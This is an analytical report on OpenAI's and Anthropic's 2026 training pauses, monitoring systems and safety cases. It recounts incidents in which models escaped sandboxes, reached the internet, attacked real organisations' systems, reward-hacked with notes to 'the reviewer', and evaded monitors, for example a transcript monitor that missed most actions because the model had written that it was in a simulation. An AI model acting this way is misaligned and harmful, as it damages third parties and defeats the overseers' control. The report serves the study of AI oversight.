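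OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the Critical rating. It confirmed the rating more than three weeks later, on 1 September, in a post called *Path to Astra*. If it had waited, Astra would have spent those weeks in the old environments. Similarly, a nuclear contractor that discovers its safety analysis may be inadequate has to make the facility safe before it finds out whether it is.

The August measures also included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them itself to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. This pause alone would not have covered the model behind the July attack, which was not intended for deployment. The relevant pause was the earlier one on running models in the research clusters. OpenAI acknowledged in September that the reinforcement learning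 pause had not halted all research.

OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it trained smaller models and ran evaluations to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Like a chemist's small first batch, a smaller model may not show how a larger one will behave. According to *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August.

### The September pause

Twenty-three days later, a research model that OpenAI was training in a supposedly internet-free environment used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

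OpenAI paused training on 20 September 2026. According to its own post, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* also gives 20 September, as does IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November post. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, which carried a wire report, gives 2 September, probably because the wire report dropped a zero.

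During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. After July it had cut many of the connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for measuring performance, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. They also escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and communicated across barriers meant to separate them.

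In August OpenAI had described network controls designed so that one compromised job or service would not be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access. The September findings show that the research environments were still much weaker than the company needed when it restarted its largest run. They do not prove that the design was bad, because OpenAI had only started to put its new requirements in place.

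Before resuming training, OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also decided to train its most capable models with no live internet access. Agents still need to practise looking things up, so they use stored copies of web pages.

Removing a model's internet connection ranks higher in the hierarchy of controls than monitoring how the model uses it. OpenAI's engineers had been trying to supervise a hazard that they could partly eliminate. The drawback is that a model trained on stored pages gets less practice with the live web, where its users will want it to work.

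### The new rules as work controls

The August rules match the safeguards to both the model's ability and what it can reach:

| Work | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Jobs that run code written by a model, or other untrusted code | Stronger sandboxes |
| Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as an earlier model called Sol | Continuous monitoring |
| Any use of Astra with tools | Continuous monitoring |
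| All work with Astra or cyber models, and other cyber-related jobs | The strictest security level |

This graded approach corrects an earlier grade that was too low. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every run that used tools.

The monitoring works in two stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it generates, and when one flags something, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. A short calculation shows why a company would use both stages. Suppose agents complete a million sessions a day and ten of them are dangerous. A detector that catches 95 per cent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand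 would produce nine or ten real alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, too many for people to investigate properly. If the second stage throws out 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones, people are left with about 10 false alarms and 9 real ones. The whole system then catches about 90 per cent of dangerous sessions, compared with 95 per cent for the detector alone.

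OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The second half-hour rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, because the work stops unless somebody can show that it is safe. This also makes it easier for a junior employee to stop an expensive run. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous. But the two periods together could allow an hour between the first concern and the pause, and the long-running model needed only about an hour to get out of its sandbox. An alert triggered by its first attempts might have come in time, but one triggered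 by the escape itself would have been too late.

OpenAI later shortened the last step. By November it had a central system called Control Room, which The Insider describes. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model requests permission from Control Room before the model generates output. Within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, the model can no longer produce output. The monitor, itself a model, can also order a stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again. Critical assemblies must likewise shut down if a safety device loses power.

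Thirty-five seconds is much better than half an hour, but it measures only the time between the decision to stop and the stop itself. Most of the delay is likely to come earlier, while the monitor detects something and people decide what it means.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it watches, so a job that keeps 1,000 chips busy running a model would need about 200 more. The percentage varies a lot between jobs, and it is smaller for a whole training run because the run also uses compute to adjust the model. Still, monitoring takes a large amount of compute for as long as it continues, and a company in a hurry would have an obvious reason to reduce it.

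### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its first guidelines for what a training team must argue before it continues. The paper says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

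*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

According to a detailed account in Chinese, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the process has these steps:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering three subjects: how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors watch it.
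2. A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time while the run is under way, the run pauses automatically.
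5. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately starts its plan for pausing every affected run.

The last step closely resembles the unreviewed safety question process in nuclear facilities. The dissent report has no real equivalent in the laboratory systems, where reviewers judge a plan without having to argue against it. Someone whose task is to find flaws in a plan probably looks harder and doesn't worry about seeming difficult. Whether the report works depends on how free that person feels to criticise a run their colleagues want to start.

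Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Under the new guidelines, one senior reviewer's veto can stop a run even if all the others want to go ahead. But all the reviewers are executives of the company that wants the model. OpenAI tries to balance this by holding the leaders of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and by counting safety in performance reviews.

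Some of the technical guidance deals with how training can teach bad habits. A model learns to take shortcuts if a faulty task gives them high scores, so the guidelines call for cleaning up the tasks by hand and with AI agents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If a grader marked models down for writing bad plans, training could produce models that keep the plans but stop writing them down. Monitors would then lose their best evidence, since trouble often shows in the reasoning.

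Records have to be tamper-proof, for instance by being kept in storage that nobody can overwrite. EcoHealth's dispute with NIH over missing laboratory notebooks is a good argument for that rule.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them three days before the restart, so it is unclear whether the runs that resumed on 1 October had safety cases of this kind. By November, every job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved one.

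The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the whole path from research through employees' use to public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Each review works as a hold point where the hazard changes. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. Once employees use a model, they may connect it to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring. OpenAI had already required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

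### Whether such a case can be rigorous

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of ability. For example, the evidence that earlier models stayed in the sandbox was accurate, but those models gave up where the long-running model kept trying.

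Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, go further and call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They use the term for a system to be deployed in a given context, so OpenAI is asking a lot of the method. The system and its context must both stay the same long enough to be examined, but training changes the system, and a misconfigured service changes the context without anyone knowing.

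The three parts of OpenAI's safety case may also fail together. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model escapes its sandbox during a run, and a 1 per cent chance that the monitors miss it. If the two are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 in 10,000. But a model skilled enough to escape the sandbox may also be skilled enough to evade the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the models that escape, the chance is 1 in 200, fifty times higher. A safety case would have to justify its assumption about how closely these failures are linked, and there is little experience to base that on.

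Supporters can reply that nuclear safety cases also contain bad estimates, such as the "extremely unlikely" rating for the plutonium plates in Idaho, and that even a weak written argument gives dissenters something to challenge. That seems right, as long as nobody treats an approved case as proof and a new discovery actually stops the training run.

### How far to trust the account

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which found the problems, chose the remedies, tested them with its own agents and decided when to restart. It has been fairly candid about its failures and says the pauses caused great cost and delay. It also says its monitor caught the September incident. That would be real evidence that the August rules worked, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

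OpenAI's statement about the restart also makes a narrow claim, that its testing had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors. There may still be routes that are harder to exploit, or that the monitors would notice only afterwards. The agents doing the testing were also no more capable than the models available at the time, so, as OpenAI accepts, a sandbox that withstood them may not withstand the next model.

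METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July attack with help from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training were outside their scope, so their report cannot settle whether somebody could have stopped the work in May or June.

In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published on 22 October, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. Training had been running for three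 weeks by then. The monitoring weakness matters especially because the 30-minute rule, the automatic pause and Control Room all depend on a monitor or a person noticing something first.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It will have access to versions of the model saved during training and will set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

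These are serious organisations with useful access. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that they have no access to Slack and can talk only to some employees, although Altman had promised them the same access as an employee. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The Department of Energy's assessors did assess this at the national laboratories, which is how they found workers skipping the contamination checks in a well-written procedure. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things.

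OpenAI has also argued that pausing hurt its competitive position, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers keep comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, based partly on perplexity, does not specify who would enforce them, and outsiders cannot check the perplexity figures the company has published.

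ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and 80 is far more than the handful OpenAI has described in detail. The company has separately told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal records that OpenAI did not choose to publish, so a court may see more than the assessors do.

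## How Anthropic delayed and restricted training in 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking its own cyber evaluations for similar problems. It stopped all the evaluations the same day because some transcripts suggested that its model Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have had no connection.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

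### A condition that nobody checked

The prompt for every exercise told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", a company named Irregular. Neither company knew the machines were online. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run, and nobody was watching the logs closely enough to notice.

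*Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a later NDTV wire report on the share-sale filing of 26 October, puts more of the blame on the partner. It describes an error that left the environment online despite instructions to disable web access. In July Anthropic had said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. The report wrongly calls the incidents previously undisclosed. It also says that the models escaped, but according to Anthropic the path was open, so they had nothing to break out of.

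On either account, the planners had recorded that the network was off, and nobody had tested it. The laser technicians in Idaho made a similar mistake about the beam, and afterwards their plant required a test with thermal paper before anyone reached in. The equivalent check here is trying to open an outside website from the test machine, which takes a few seconds.

The scope of the work was also poorly defined. None of the prompts said which systems the model could attack, and in one exercise the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Some models could not reach the intended target, so they looked for another one. In the January incident, the model attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The water company's repair crews could hand over a job they could not finish, but this model apparently had no such option.

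In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, which had reasoned that they were in a simulation. By September it thought that this reasoning had been biased towards continuing. Staff had rerun the models from points in the transcripts with different evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped on its own during the original exercise but continued in most of the reruns.

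Planners therefore cannot rely on a model to stop when the job no longer matches the plan. Anthropic believes that isolating the machines as intended would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation would not have helped in a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

### How long it took to notice

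The office of U.S. Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The fourth incident went undetected even longer, from January until staff found it in August.

The July search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 100 runs would have had a less than 1 per cent chance of including one. While collecting material for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from machines with internet access. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious.

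Anthropic measured a weakness in using Claude as the reviewer. One of its monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. Mythos 5 had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When staff removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A safety reviewer who relies on the researcher's description of an experiment has a similar problem.

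### What Anthropic paused

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company responded by halting outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halting its own. Both had resumed under new conditions by the time of the post.

Testing partners must now verify before every evaluation that the sandbox connects only to the model, which makes the check a hold point. They should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. Prompts must state the scope and should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. This small change is sensible because an instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to have internet access, while a claim that it has none would no longer be useful.

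The company also paused training its unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment consists of a task, the tools the model may use and the method for scoring its work. By 31 August most of this training had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the new monitoring software.

Anthropic does not give its criteria for "higher-risk" in the main text of the post, so outsiders cannot judge whether it paused the right environments. It does explain that cyber evaluations are unusually dangerous because they favour models that persist and find ways round obstacles, and because it runs them many thousands of times. Both reasons could also apply to training environments.

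The new software looks for attempts to probe or escape an environment, and for unexpected internet access. In evaluations, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the training version to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, much as OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders. Anthropic says its blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. That is encouraging, but staff built the monitors after those incidents, so the result is weaker evidence that they will catch new cases.

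### Earlier repairs to the training environments

Anthropic had been restricting its training since before the July discovery. In February it noticed signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview, such as notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Staff discarded three days of reinforcement learning, went back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared, and changed the environments. Unlike most laboratory work, training can be undone exactly by returning to a saved checkpoint, provided that people notice the problem and the model has not affected anything outside training.

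By spring, staff were creating environments faster than they could check them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. Reviewers flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. The owners had to fix each flagged environment and have it recertified before it could be used in another training run.

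The review depended on people accepting its warnings, but Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct ones as false alarms. This left faulty environments in training for longer.

To see how much faulty training environments matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real ones that allowed cheating. Staff then put the model in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, where it attacked in 38 per cent of runs. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked. The simulation had easy targets, so it cannot show how often a model would do this on real systems, but the difference is large enough to justify treating the scoring of a task as a possible hazard, one that a check of the network connection would not find.

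### Delaying the next model

The delay announced in the autumn concerned pre-training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained it in an essay on 30 November. The October filing had already mentioned a delay, with a different emphasis:

| | Share-sale filing, 26 October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks, from November to January |
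| Reason | Protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft | Improve security and alignment |
| Connection with an incident | Cyber incidents described separately | None, according to Amodei |

(A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model.)

These are probably the same delay, though the reports do not quite rule out two separate ones. "More than a month" is consistent with six weeks, and the reasons overlap, since protecting the weights is part of security. If the work was due to start in November, there was nothing yet to halt on 26 October, despite NDTV's headline.

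According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. The filing is consistent with this, because it links the incidents to the paused evaluations and training environments. But Anthropic wrote in August that the July incidents made better cyber defences more urgent than it had believed. The incidents probably affected how much security work the company wanted to finish first, even if none of them caused the delay.

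The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number means little unless the severity of the issues is known. This work can find faults in computers, networks and permissions, but it cannot show how the next model will behave, because that model does not exist yet.

Amodei said the delay would continue beyond January if he was not satisfied with progress. Neither Reuters nor WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, mentions a measure of satisfactory progress. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to product work. Similar criteria for January, if published, would help show whether the company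 had finished the work or was just unwilling to wait longer.

### A fourteen-day wait

Anthropic also introduced an experimental rule for models that advance the frontier. For 14 days after training such a model, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, which then do the same. Earlier in November, METR had reported that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and thought this was largely because of help from AI.

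Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between that and a 14-day wait matters more when models follow one another quickly. If a successor takes 180 days to develop and the full wait is added to that, a 14-day wait lengthens the process by 8 per cent and a 90-day wait by 50 per cent. If AI help cut development to 30 days, the same waits would lengthen it by 47 and 300 per cent. However fast development became, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year in which each model helps to build the next, and a 90-day wait at most four. These figures overstate the effect on the whole schedule because staff can keep working with an older model during the wait.

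The wait can reveal problems only if people use the two weeks to test the new model and read its transcripts before it starts helping with its successor. Two weeks is enough time for many sessions of the length seen in the incidents. But Anthropic's testing before release had not warned it that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. The company had never tried a cyber exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. It has now added one. Business Standard points out that there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor, so it is unclear what result would justify a longer wait.

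Much of the risk also falls outside the rule. It doesn't cover models still in training or models that staff are testing for hacking skills, so it would not have prevented any of the four incidents. Somebody must decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims to improve capability. Fixing slow training software, for example, could plausibly count as either maintenance or capability research.

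### Assessing risk before release

Written risk assessments can also catch problems. Amodei (2026) lists them first among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and says Anthropic has long supported requiring them for models on sale. An assessment at that point comes too late to prevent the kind of harm described here, because the models involved broke into real systems during testing. Anthropic's August Risk Report does cover how the company monitors its internal agents. Amodei also wants the law to block both training and release when a model reaches certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements.

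An assessment can bring together known weaknesses and make someone responsible for them, but it is less likely to reveal a behaviour that the underlying tests missed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz values the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish because they often contain embarrassing or alarming facts. He doubts that a law could specify such reports in a way that would stop an unwilling company from gaming the requirements.

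### Rules the company can rewrite

Anthropic made these rules itself and can change them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the main document on how it manages dangerous capabilities, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that promise. The news site Semafor reported the same month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

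Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic may seldom have a lead large enough to trigger a pause under its own policy.

After a close reading of Anthropic's share-sale filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would welcome embedded outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unilaterally. He also found that the core of its business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if this failed. The 14-day wait restricts that work, so there will be pressure to keep the wait short.

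Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that it is possible to build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that the essay doesn't explain why Amodei expects the company to notice if it should stop. The incidents support this objection, since one went unnoticed for about seven months.

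Amodei also says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The delay is some evidence for this, because the company chose it despite the weaker policy. Reuters reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. But Amodei wrote that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants federal rules that states can make stricter.

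Outsiders can check some of what Anthropic does. Its agreement with METR to investigate the incidents ran for an initial eight weeks and gave METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information. Mowshowitz complains that embedded evaluators get too little access at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators could check the 14-day wait fairly easily if Anthropic gave them the date training ended and the records of who used the model for what.
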